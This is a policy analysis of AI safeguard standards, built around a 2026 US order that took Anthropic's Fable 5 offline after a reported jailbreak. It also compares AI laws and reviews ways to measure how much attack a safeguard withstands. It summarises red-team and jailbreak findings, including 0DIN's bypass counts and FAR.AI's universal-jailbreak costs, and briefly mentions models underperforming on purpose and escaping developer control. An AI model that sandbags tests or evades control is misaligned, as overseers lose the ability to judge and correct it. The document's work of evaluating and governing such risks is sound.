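| 15 | If perfect resistance is impossible, perhaps a better attitude from Anthropic | Axios |
| 17 | Nobody can circumvent the guardrails | WIRED |

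Only the last of these demands is a zero-risk standard. It may have been the view of a few officials, or a bargaining position, and the government as a whole may never have adopted it. If officials meant it literally, they were contradicting the Commerce Department's own standards agency, NIST, which had announced on the day Fable launched that meeting such a standard was impossible. Anthropic had to work out which of the demands it needed to meet.

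### What ended the dispute

The government made its first concession on 26 June, when Lutnick wrote that talks had "yielded significant progress" and let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to certain trusted partners. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts their number at over 100 US companies and federal agencies. Fable stayed offline. The government restored the version with fewer safeguards first because it knew who would be using it, and officials evidently had more confidence in vetting users than in the guardrails.

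On 30 June Lutnick lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier to target the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The classifier also produced more false positives in ordinary coding, roughly as Moussouris had predicted.

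CAISI tested the safeguards from before and after the change. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both sets were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the government's own testers thought highly of the safeguards that had prompted the order. Lutnick was less specific in his public statement, writing that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5".

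Anthropic also made commitments about the future:

- It will give the government early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials can test both before a broad release.
- It will notify the government when it identifies a significant jailbreak, and share the new safeguards it builds in response.
- It will put dedicated teams and computing power into joint research.
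- It will work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

Separately, it began drafting a scale for rating how severe a jailbreak is, together with Amazon and other companies.

None of this makes the guardrails impossible to circumvent. The 99% figure covers one technique and doesn't apply to any that Amazon didn't report. In the same announcement, Anthropic repeated that it expected people to find more jailbreaks, and the government still let Fable back on the market. The settlement is much closer to the patch for the known problem that Sacks had asked for on 13 June, with closer supervision added.

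It is hard to tell how much the patch contributed. Anthropic had other reasons to resolve the dispute. It was preparing to go public and, as Bove points out, investors would worry about a government that could switch off its products at will. Officials got earlier access to future models and a more responsive company, which they could reasonably value more than a classifier. But a safety standard is difficult for anybody else to apply if a developer can partly meet it by improving its relationship with officials.

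### Known bypasses of Fable 5

Amazon's technique wasn't the only one that worked. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that when Fable came out, the security company 0DIN tried jailbreaks it already knew about, and 11 succeeded. It counted 91 that worked on Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. The shutdown interrupted 0DIN's testing of Fable, so 11 is a minimum. Fable may also have improved less than these counts suggest, because developers have had the best chance to block jailbreaks that are already known.

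A larger academic test, *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), used automated attacks to pursue 7,826 harmful goals. Both models resisted most of them, but most of the successes came from attacks that adapted to the model's responses. CNAS, citing Anthropic's documentation, says the UK's AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it within days to longer tasks in which the model acts as an agent.

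All of these results predate the new classifier. On 30 June, Anthropic said that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 and that every bypass reported so far was minor. It also invited outside researchers to submit new bypasses through a public reporting programme. Given the count of 11, a literal zero-risk standard would have kept Fable offline, because even a perfect fix for Amazon's technique would have left other bypasses to find.

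### Where the order behaved like a zero-risk law

The order most closely resembles a zero-risk law in what triggered it. A single reported bypass was enough, and officials named no level of harm below which they would have left the model alone. The Delaney Clause likewise sets no minimum level of harm once the FDA has found that an additive causes cancer. Officials did have a threshold for which models worried them, the capability of Mythos, but they described it in an anonymous remark to a reporter, and another developer can't test its model against that.

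The order also had an effect like the Delaney paradox, in which a strict rule for new pesticides kept older, more dangerous ones in use. While Fable was offline, Anthropic's customers could still use Opus 4.8, on which 0DIN had found about eight times as many working jailbreaks. The parallel is only partial, because a jailbroken Opus 4.8 can do less damage than a jailbroken Fable.

Officials retreated from the strict demand, as Congress did when it stopped the FDA from banning saccharin. Congress had to pass a law, but Lutnick could lift the order by letter because no statute or regulation required him to keep the model offline until its safeguards met a standard. This flexibility helped Fable's users but left other developers unsure what the government would require of them. Christopher Padilla, who ran export controls under President George W. Bush, welcomed the outcome but criticised "ad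 hoc, transactional policymaking", according to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*. Such policymaking had already affected OpenAI, which initially limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners at the administration's request.

Public Citizen could hold the FDA to the Delaney Clause's wording in court, but nobody could do the same with a demand that officials had made through the press.

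The order also came without the delay typical of zero-risk laws. The EPA put off listing air pollutants for years, but the Commerce Department acted about a day after Jassy's call. It could move that quickly because stopping one model didn't oblige it to stop any others.

There is little sign yet that companies have stopped looking for jailbreaks, though a rule that punishes every discovery would encourage them to stop. Anthropic expanded its search and promised to report what it found, but it made that promise while officials were keeping its most valuable product offline. The next company to find a flaw in its own model will know that one report led to that shutdown.

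## How AI laws and proposals set the required level of safety

When US officials took Fable 5 offline, no federal statute specified how strong its safeguards had to be. Legislators in Europe, the United States and China have been trying to write such standards since 2021. Several of their proposals began with near-absolute wording, but most of that wording never became law.

The table ranks these texts, roughly from strictest to loosest, by what a developer would have to do after somebody bypassed its safeguard once and nobody was hurt. The SAFE AI Act's place is a guess because its standards don't exist yet.

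| Text | Status | Required level of safety | After one harmless bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 1064 | Vetoed in 2025 | A chatbot "not foreseeably capable" of listed harms | Keep children off the chatbot |
| California SB 1047, first version | Softened in 2024 | Dangerous abilities "reasonably" excluded, or strong safeguards | Possibly lose an exemption from other duties |
| SAFE AI Act | Draft, December 2026 | Standards the government would write | Depends on those standards |
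| EU code of practice | In use, voluntary | "Acceptable" risk and sufficiently robust safeguards | Reassess the risk if the bypass undermines the safety argument |
| China's generative AI rules | In force | At least 95% refusal on a set of forbidden questions | Correct the model and report any illegal output |
| California SB 1047, final version | Vetoed in 2024 | "Reasonable care" | Nothing, if the developer had been careful |
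| Anthropic's draft bill | Proposed in 2026 | No imminent risk of mass casualties or huge damage | Nothing |
| California, New York and Illinois frontier laws | Enacted | Whatever the developer's own published framework promises | Nothing, unless it broke its own framework |
| Executive Order 14409 | In force, voluntary | No published level | Nothing under the order itself |

### Three near-absolute drafts

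The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act required the training data for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". Large datasets don't meet that standard. The same year, the computer scientist Curtis Northcutt and colleagues estimated that at least 6% of the labels were wrong in one widely used part of ImageNet, a collection of photographs for testing image recognition. The proposal set a fine of up to 6% of a company's worldwide turnover for breaking the data rule, the same maximum as for AI practices it banned outright.

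The final Act of 2024 requires data that are "to the best extent possible, free of errors" in view of the system's purpose, and the maximum fine for a breach is 3% of turnover. The requirement is still demanding because it doesn't mention cost, but a developer no longer automatically breaks the law if the data contain one mislabelled photograph.

California's SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, covered only very large models. A developer could avoid most of the bill's duties by making a "positive safety determination" before training. This required it to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have, or come close to having, a hazardous capability, such as helping somebody build a weapon of mass destruction. The developer also had to account for capabilities that outside experts could bring out by modifying the model later. Developers can't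 predict a new model's abilities well enough to meet this standard, so the exemption would probably have helped only those whose models were weaker than existing ones.

A developer that couldn't make the determination could still train its model and release it with safeguards, as long as no unreasonable risk remained. The bill therefore never set a zero-risk standard, although its easiest route required something close to one.

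By August 2024, after AI companies objected, the legislature had dropped the determination. It had also replaced a requirement for "reasonable assurance" of safety with one for "reasonable care", the ordinary test in negligence cases. Under that test, a court asks whether the developer took the precautions a careful developer would have taken, so a jailbreak counts against the developer only if carelessness caused it.

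Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill anyway. He objected mainly that it selected models by size and cost, regardless of how people used them, so it would not cover a small but dangerous model. The veto is therefore weak evidence of whether "reasonable care" was too strict.

In 2025, the California legislature passed AB 1064, a bill on companion chatbots, which are designed to act as friends or confidants. The bill would have stopped companies from offering one to a child unless it was "not foreseeably capable" of certain harms. These included encouraging self-harm or disordered eating, having sexually explicit conversations, and putting agreement with the child ahead of the facts.

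"Foreseeably capable" covers what a chatbot can do, even if it rarely does it. Everybody in the industry foresees jailbreaks, so it is hard to see how a company could have offered any chatbot of this kind to a 15-year-old under the bill. That October, Newsom vetoed it, warning that it might lead to "a total ban on the use of these products by minors". On the same day he signed a milder law, SB 243, which requires companies to have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and to take "reasonable measures" against sexual images.

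The stricter bill had a reasonable case behind it. Parents had blamed chatbots for their children's suicides, and a teenager who loses a chatbot companion loses less than diabetics would have lost if saccharin had been banned. Adults could have kept using the products. Anyone who accepts that trade-off should be willing to defend a ban for children, and the veto message at least made the issue explicit.

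### What Europe calls acceptable

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to reduce risks "in as far as technically feasible" through the system's design. The residual risk must be "judged to be acceptable". In most cases the provider makes that judgement first, and a regulator can challenge it later. The 2021 proposal had required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible", so Parliament and the member states softened this wording too, though less than they softened the data rule.

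Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". They must also be resilient against outsiders who try to alter their behaviour, but the article doesn't specify how resilient. Someone has to decide what "appropriate" means, just as US officials had to decide what "safe" meant under the Clean Air Act. Europe's standards bodies are supposed to supply the details, but they fell behind schedule. The requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring.

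A general-purpose model like Fable 5 falls under separate duties for models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Being powerful doesn't by itself make the model high-risk under these articles. Developers of systemic-risk models must test them against attack and "assess and mitigate" the risks, but the Act again gives no figure for how safe the models must be.

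A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, adds detail to the Act and gives developers who sign it a recognised way to show that they comply. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed, while Meta refused. Signatories must define in advance what level of each systemic risk they will accept, with a safety margin, and go ahead with a model only if its risks fall within that level. Their safeguards must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", and the code gives jailbreaking as an example.

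If somebody bypasses a safeguard once, the code doesn't require the developer to withdraw the model. The developer must update its safety report if it has reason to think the bypass materially undermines its argument that the risk is acceptable. A universal jailbreak for biological weapons would probably do that, but the few known software flaws that Amazon's researchers found through Fable probably would not. The separate duty to report "serious incidents" applies only after real harm, such as a death or the disruption of critical infrastructure.

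Of the laws in force, this one comes closest to addressing the right question about a jailbreak. Its weakness is that the developer chooses the acceptable level, so a company can make compliance easier by choosing a lenient one. An outsider who disagrees has no agreed figure to cite.

### Three American states, and no required level

California's SB 53, which Newsom signed a year after vetoing SB 1047, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of one incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

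The law doesn't set a level of safety that a developer's framework must achieve. Suppose one company promises to suspend a model whenever someone finds a universal jailbreak, and another promises to "consider appropriate action". If both suffer the same jailbreak and do nothing, only the first has broken the law, so a cautious lawyer would advise it to promise less next time.

The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, would have forbidden developers to release a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that the legislature rewrite it to resemble California's law, and the rewrite removed the prohibition. The new version requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours.

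Illinois followed in 2026 with a similar law. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, written just after the Illinois legislature passed its bill, compares the three state laws with a federal draft. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the stricter state bills failed and the modest ones that became law mirrored what the industry already did. The history of SB 1047 and the RAISE Act fits that description well.

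AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends the result, calling mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. The argument is fair against rules that name particular safeguards, since a requirement to install the best classifier of 2024 would be useless by now. It is a less convincing reason not to set any level of safety, because a limit on risk needn't become obsolete when the technology changes.

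Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a campaign group, takes the contrary view. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* objects that no law requires a developer's safety practices to "adequately address the risks". According to ARI, each of the three leading developers has weakened or worked around its own commitments over the past two years. If so, a law that mainly enforces those commitments protects the public less each time a company weakens them.

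How officials carry out these laws could still change how much the laws achieve. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, argues that California's choices in carrying out SB 53 will affect AI governance well beyond the state. But officials carrying out a law can't add a safety level that the legislature left out.

### China's pass marks

China has written numbers into its rules. Before offering a chatbot to the public, a company has to assess its safety, and a technical document of February 2024, which later became the basis of a national standard, gives the pass marks:

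- From a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, testers draw at least 1,000. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.
- From at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, testers draw at least 300. It must refuse at least 95% of them.
- From at least 500 questions that it should answer, testers also draw at least 300. It may refuse no more than 5%.

None of the American or European texts in the table has an equivalent of the third requirement, which limits how many harmless requests a safeguard may block. The limit prevents Chinese developers from passing the refusal test in the easiest way, by refusing everything.

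The sample is small, though. A model can answer 15 of 300 forbidden questions and still pass. A model that would answer 7% of such questions overall would still pass about one time in ten by luck, assuming the questions were independent. The figures are also a better measure of how a model handles ordinary questions than of how it handles determined attacks. Many of the categories concern content the Chinese government considers politically harmful, such as calls to overthrow the state, so a high score is weak evidence of whether the model would help build a weapon.

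Alongside these tolerances, China's 2023 measures on generative AI forbid services to produce certain illegal content even once. A provider that discovers such content must stop the output, correct the model through further training or similar measures, and report it to the authorities. So even if a model passed every test, one successful bypass can legally oblige its provider to repair it, though not to withdraw it.

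This arrangement is better designed than a plain zero-risk rule, at least in form, because a company can know before launch whether it has passed and must still act on failures the test missed. In practice, a Chinese company also has to worry about how officials will react to one embarrassing answer, and meeting the pass marks offers little protection against that.

### An executive order without a standard

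President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026, ten days before his Commerce Department restricted Fable 5. The order's pre-release review is voluntary, so a company does not violate the order if it refuses the review or if its safeguard later fails.

According to AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*, the government isn't publishing the framework for these reviews. Only participating companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, will see the details. Keeping particular tests secret may be justified because an attacker could learn from them, but that reason doesn't apply to the level of protection the tests are meant to establish. Companies outside the process can't prepare for a standard they haven't seen.

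In August, five Democratic senators asked the Trump administration how officials judge a model's risk to national security, according to Senator Gillibrand's office's *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), published by Senator Schiff's office, they said that laboratories may be overcorrecting in response to a "black-box" process, and mentioned a model whose refusals interfered with digital forensics and responses to cyberattacks. The senators feared that customers would switch to Chinese models, which might carry other risks.

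A secret standard, like a zero-risk one, can lead developers to block far more than they need to. A company has good reason to do this if it doesn't know how many failures officials will tolerate and a single failure could take its best product offline.

### What Congress is considering

By early December 2026, Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up testing of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ mainly in who would decide what counts as dangerous.

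The SAFE AI Act is the most demanding. Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy released an outline on 19 November and a discussion draft on 2 December. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and government evaluators inside the companies would test each model before release or internal use. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Jacobs's office, describes civil penalties for violations and a "targeted emergency authority" for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger".

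If officials read the words naturally, a minor bypass wouldn't trigger that emergency power. Officials haven't written the ordinary standards, so their requirements are unknown. Officials could adopt a pass mark, an acceptable level of risk or, in principle, a rule that no safeguard may fail. Most of the Act wouldn't take effect for 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem.

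Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. As with food additives, the strictness of this requirement would depend on what the applicant has to show.

The FRONTIER Act has changed the most. The July version (U.S. House of Representatives, *The FRONTIER Act*) refers to "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which leaves someone to decide what is acceptable. Hashim and colleagues point out that the version Representative Lori Trahan put forward in December contains no binding federal safety standards.

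The FRONTIER Act's July provisions on emergencies were more precise. The commerce secretary could restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but the developer could ask for a quick hearing at which the secretary had to justify the order, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Representative Trahan's office. The federal government could not use any other power on those grounds. If this had been law in June, Anthropic could have made officials defend their view of Amazon's findings at such a hearing. Officials might still have relied on their separate worry about foreign access.

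That version would also have required developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. *Congress moves at tech pace* counts four kinds of incident, three of which needn't involve any harm. This is a sensible way to treat small failures, because the regulator can learn from near misses without punishing anybody, which gives the developer less reason to avoid looking for them.

Anthropic has been circulating its own draft bill, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Under the draft, a model could be blocked only if there were a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 people being killed or seriously injured. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Registered outside evaluators would examine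 the models, and developers could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that this could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. The main difficulty is the word "imminent". Someone who learns from a jailbroken model how to grow a pathogen might need months to do it, and officials may have no sign that any particular person is trying. On a strict reading, officials could know that a safeguard was useless and still be unable to act. The bill would have protected Anthropic from an order like the one in June, so its thresholds deserve some suspicion.

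Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in a November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed evaluators inside the laboratories, a government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. A waiting period is easier to check than a level of risk, but somebody still has to decide which models are "much stronger".

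*US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, September 2026) reported that senators were discussing a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The proposal is close to the final version of SB 1047, except that an official could ask for this proof before anything went wrong.

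*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* proposes a scale of hazard levels, each with its own required safeguards. National laboratories, NIST and the security and health agencies would publish the scale within six months. It is modeled on the Department of Energy's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Both systems require operators to have safeguards that match the hazard, and one failure doesn't by itself prove a violation.

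AI models are harder to classify by risk than nuclear facilities. The Department of Energy can sort a facility largely by how much of each radioactive material it holds, because physicists know roughly what a given quantity could do if it escaped. Nobody has a comparable measure of the harm an AI model could do. Biosafety levels are probably a better guide because they rely more on expert judgement, but they too draw on decades of experience with which precautions contain which germs.

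The lack of good measurements affects most of these plans. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes OpenAI's proposed federal framework because the framework's severe-risk evaluations, audits and comparable reports all depend on methods that don't exist yet. A regulator that has to publish standards before these methods exist may base them on whatever is easy to count.

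None of the proposals requires perfect safeguards, and the campaigners who want tougher laws don't ask for them either. ARI (2026), a letter to Senate leaders from a coalition of organisations, calls for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits. It doesn't ask for standards that allow no risk, even though one signatory, Public Citizen, had previously sued to enforce the Delaney Clause.

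### If the worst case has no limit

Supporters of near-absolute rules for AI have a more serious argument than supporters of the Delaney Clause had. A bad food dye can harm only the people who eat it, but *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, argues that AI has no such limit. The paper is part of a series published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers have long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone. It points out that a failed construction project can't kill a billion people, whereas leading AI developers themselves discuss the risk of human extinction.

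A review of the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, in versions dating from December 2023 to March 2025, found that each company listed dangers it could foresee, tested its models for them and planned safeguards. None stated how much residual risk it would accept or described how it would estimate the total.

Collman and colleagues think this hides several gaps. Tests can show that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one, because better prompting or further training may bring out an ability the test missed. A capable model might also do badly on purpose. And the company may have left a danger off its list. Anthropic, for example, excluded highly persuasive AI from its commitments because it didn't yet understand the risk well enough. The critics reply that not understanding a risk is no evidence that it is small.

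They add that a defense covering 99% of the ways to attack a system can stop only 1% of attacks, since attackers will look for the gap. This is the worst case, in which attackers find the gap quickly and share it.

Some of the details are dated because the companies have revised their frameworks, but the main criticism doesn't depend on those details. A developer that continues because it thinks the total risk is low enough is relying on an estimate, even if nobody has written it down. Collman and colleagues want developers to publish that estimate, as NASA publishes estimates of the chance that a mission will fail. They accept that the number may be a guess and expect outsiders to criticize it. Their proposal seems right, provided nobody treats the guess as a measurement.

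How safe a model needs to be depends heavily on how much harm it could do. Suppose a model creates a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a disaster that kills a billion people. The expected toll is 100,000 deaths a year, more than twice the number who die on American roads. To bring it below one death a year, the chance would have to be less than one in a billion. By the rule of three, it would take about three billion years without a disaster to establish that from experience alone.

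If the possible harm is large enough, the acceptable risk may be far too small for any test to confirm. This is the strongest argument for a standard close to zero risk, and it doesn't require treating the harm as infinite. Its strength depends on whether a particular model could plausibly cause such a disaster. The argument doesn't apply to a model that, when jailbroken, can do nothing worse than find software flaws that other models also find.

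Several researchers hope to replace testing with proof. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others propose three components: a mathematical model of the world, a precise specification of what must not happen, and a verifier that checks a proof that the AI will comply. For an AI running a chemical plant, the world model might describe how the valves affect the pressure, the specification might forbid pressure above some limit, and the verifier would accept only control programs proven to keep the pressure below that limit.

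The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the world model. If the engineers left out a corroded pipe, the proof could be correct and the plant could still explode. Guaranteeing the safety of a general chatbot is much harder because the specification has to cover what people might do with its answers. Even if a machine could prove anything provable, someone would still have to define "helping to make a weapon" precisely enough to distinguish a vaccine researcher from a terrorist who asks the same question. The approach looks more promising for narrow systems that control equipment.

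Even its advocates would also accept a proven upper limit on the probability of harm, which allows some residual risk. Collman and colleagues likewise want developers to stop when the estimated risk exceeds the expected benefit. They expect the risk to exceed the benefit in any honest estimate for building superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, but a developer could in principle pass this test.

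### A ban under another name

If no useful model can meet a safety rule, the rule bans every useful model it covers. That may be the right policy. Someone who believes that the next generation of models has a real chance of killing everybody should want to stop it, even if that means losing some helpful software. But legislators should then decide whether they want a ban, which they can't do properly in a debate about the strength of a classifier.

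Anyone who writes an explicit ban has to decide which models it covers, how long it lasts and what would end it. They also have to consider models that people have already downloaded, and developers in other countries. A rule that safeguards must never fail leaves all of this undecided. Because every developer breaks such a rule, officials can also choose whom to punish.

A requirement that nobody can jailbreak a public product would probably also miss much of the danger. It does nothing about a model that escapes its developer's control before release, or one that a foreign government steals. Collman and colleagues warn that training a model can itself be catastrophic, and they criticise Anthropic's framework for having no standards for that stage. A company could comply with the jailbreak requirement by never releasing its most dangerous model and using it only to build the next one.

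Supporters can reply that a strict condition is fairer than a permanent ban, because it gives developers a way to show that their systems are safe. That argument works if the condition can be met. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published a statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that development could be safe and controllable. People can disagree about whether scientists will ever reach that consensus, but the statement openly proposes a prohibition rather than a routine product standard.

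A tactical argument for requiring perfect safety is that legislators may vote for it even if they would never vote for a ban. The Delaney Clause passed easily in 1958 in roughly this way, and Congress later had to intervene to keep saccharin from being banned under it.

The SAFE AI Act shows that legislators can be more direct. One provision would let CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, make companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and keep a specified level of human oversight. According to Hashim and colleagues, this would in effect allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research. Members of Congress can debate and vote on whether the danger justifies the delay this would cause.

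## Ways to measure how much attack a safeguard withstands

A legislator who doesn't want a ban has to say how strong a safeguard must be. Engineers have long done this for products that everyone knows can be defeated. They describe an attacker, limit the attacker's time or tools, and decide what counts as a failure. AI testers are now trying several versions of this approach, with mixed success.

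### Pill bottles, safes and smart cards

US law on child-resistant packaging explicitly accepts that some children will open the packages. The Poison Prevention Packaging Act of 1970, which covers many medicines and household chemicals, calls for packages that are "significantly difficult" for children under five to open within a reasonable time. Under the Act, this does not mean packages "which all such children cannot open".

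The test uses pairs of children aged 42 to 51 months, who get five minutes to open the package however they like. A tester then shows those who failed how to do it, tells them they may use their teeth, and gives them another five minutes. To pass, the package must keep out at least 85% of the children before the demonstration and at least 80% by the end. Testers begin with 50 children and add more if the result is close, up to 200, at which point a package can pass even if 40 children open it.

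Blister packs have a different definition of failure, because a child may get at only one or two pills. It counts as a failure if the child gets at more than eight, or fewer if a smaller number could cause serious harm.

A package that nobody could open would pass the children's test, so the rules also require a test with 100 adults aged 50 to 70. Each gets five minutes to open the package, then one minute to open it again and close it properly. At least 90% must succeed. Until the 1990s the adults in this test were 18 to 45. Many older people couldn't manage the caps, and some left them off, which left visiting grandchildren unprotected.

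This imperfect standard seems to have worked. Gregory Rodgers, an economist at the agency that enforces the law, estimated in 1996 that child-resistant packaging for prescription drugs had prevented about 460 deaths of young children since 1974.

Makers of burglary-resistant safes advertise how long their products last under attack. UL, a US testing company, rates a safe TL-15 if its testers can't get in within 15 minutes using hand tools and portable power tools. TL-30 means 30 minutes with a wider set of tools, and TRTL-30 adds cutting torches. The clock runs only while a tool is working on the safe, and the testers can study the manufacturer's drawings beforehand. Unless the label says otherwise, they attack only the door and front, so the rating doesn't cover attacks through the back.

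A safe that resists attack for fifteen minutes may be enough if an alarm brings the police in ten, so a bank can choose a safe based on how quickly its alarm brings the police. Similarly, an AI developer can rely on a weaker barrier if it notices attacks quickly.

The Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying products such as smart cards, describe the attacker in more detail. Evaluators look for ways to break the product and score each by what an attacker would need to carry it out. The example below is invented.

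| What the attacker needs | Range of points | Example | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0 (up to a day) to 19 (over six months) | Two weeks | 2 |
| Expertise | 0 (none) to 8 (several kinds of expert) | One expert | 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 (public) to 11 (closely held secrets) | Restricted documents | 3 |
| Access to the product | 0 (unlimited) to 10 (difficult) | Easy | 1 |
| Equipment | 0 (standard) to 9 (several custom-built tools) | Standard | 0 |
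| Total | | | 12 |

A "basic" attacker can manage attacks that score up to 9 points, and an "enhanced-basic" attacker up to 13. If the easiest attack the evaluators find scores 10 to 13 points, they can certify the product against basic attackers but no stronger ones. For certification at the top level, every attack they find must score at least 25 points. Attacks beyond the chosen level can remain, and these are called residual vulnerabilities.

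The company seeking a certificate usually pays the laboratory and has some say in which attacker its product is tested against. In 2002, when many people were attacking Windows, Microsoft's Windows 2000 earned a certificate based partly on requirements that assumed a "non-hostile and well-managed user community".

Smart card evaluators score the effort of finding an attack separately from the effort of repeating it. The distinction matters even more for jailbreaks, because an expert may spend days finding one that others can then copy in seconds.

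An AI safeguard's rating goes out of date much sooner than a child-resistant package's, because attackers keep improving and developers keep changing the product. Each year's four-year-olds are no better at opening bottles than the previous year's, so a package that passed in 1998 would probably pass today.

### The price of a jailbreak

In July 2026 FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, estimated what it would cost an attacker to find a universal jailbreak for each of four leading models. Its testers began with 67 known techniques, which combine into more than 100 million attacks. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500.

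The testers tried each combination on eight harmful requests in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. If a combination worked on at least half the requests in an area, they tried it on 24 new ones. If it still worked on half, they tried it on all 72 requests for that area and counted it as universal if it worked on at least 75% of them.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | In 500 chosen by an expert | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
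|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

The cost depends mainly on how many combinations an attacker has to try. About one in 16 random combinations worked on Grok 4.5, so the $58 cost works out to less than $4 per try. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary of the results, reports a lower cost of $24 for Grok in the cyber area alone.

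Newer models weren't always safer. Ten of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3, and none were on Grok 4.5. But Grok 4.5 did no better in the other four areas, and the random search found more universal jailbreaks overall for Grok 4.5 than for Grok 4.3.

The gap between the two pairs of models is too large to be explained by details of the method. The zeros are harder to interpret. By the rule of three, if 1,000 randomly chosen combinations all fail, up to about 3 in 1,000 of all combinations could still be universal jailbreaks. With 100 million possible combinations, that would be up to about 300,000. The $14,000 is also only a lower limit, and it would rise if FAR.AI ran a larger test and again found nothing, even though the model hadn't changed.

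An AI model judged the answers, and FAR.AI compared its verdicts with people's on 600 of them. The model rarely counted a failed attack as a success, but it missed 23.6% of the answers that people considered real jailbreaks, and 33% of those in biology. If the biology misses were spread evenly across requests, a technique that worked on every request would score about 67% and usually wouldn't count as universal. The misses can't have been spread quite that evenly, since FAR.AI found ten universal techniques for Grok 4.3. Still, it found none for Grok 4.5 in biology, and it may have missed some because of the model's errors.

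*AI Security Leaderboard* answers that the error rates were similar enough across models for the comparisons to hold. That is probably right for the ranking, but it would be a weaker defence if a regulator used "no universal jailbreaks found" as a pass mark.

FAR.AI also left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, because running them at this scale would have cost too much. Such attacks are often the most effective against well-defended models. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.5, though the UK's AI Security Institute had found one in April. OpenAI may have fixed that one before FAR.AI's test, but the contrast suggests that a clean result is weak evidence that a model can withstand a skilled and patient attacker.

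The dollar figures are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit, which would take most people a long time to build. They presumably also depend on what developers charge for each query, so a price cut could make a model look easier to break. FAR.AI also didn't check whether the harmful answers were accurate, or how much they would help someone with a search engine.

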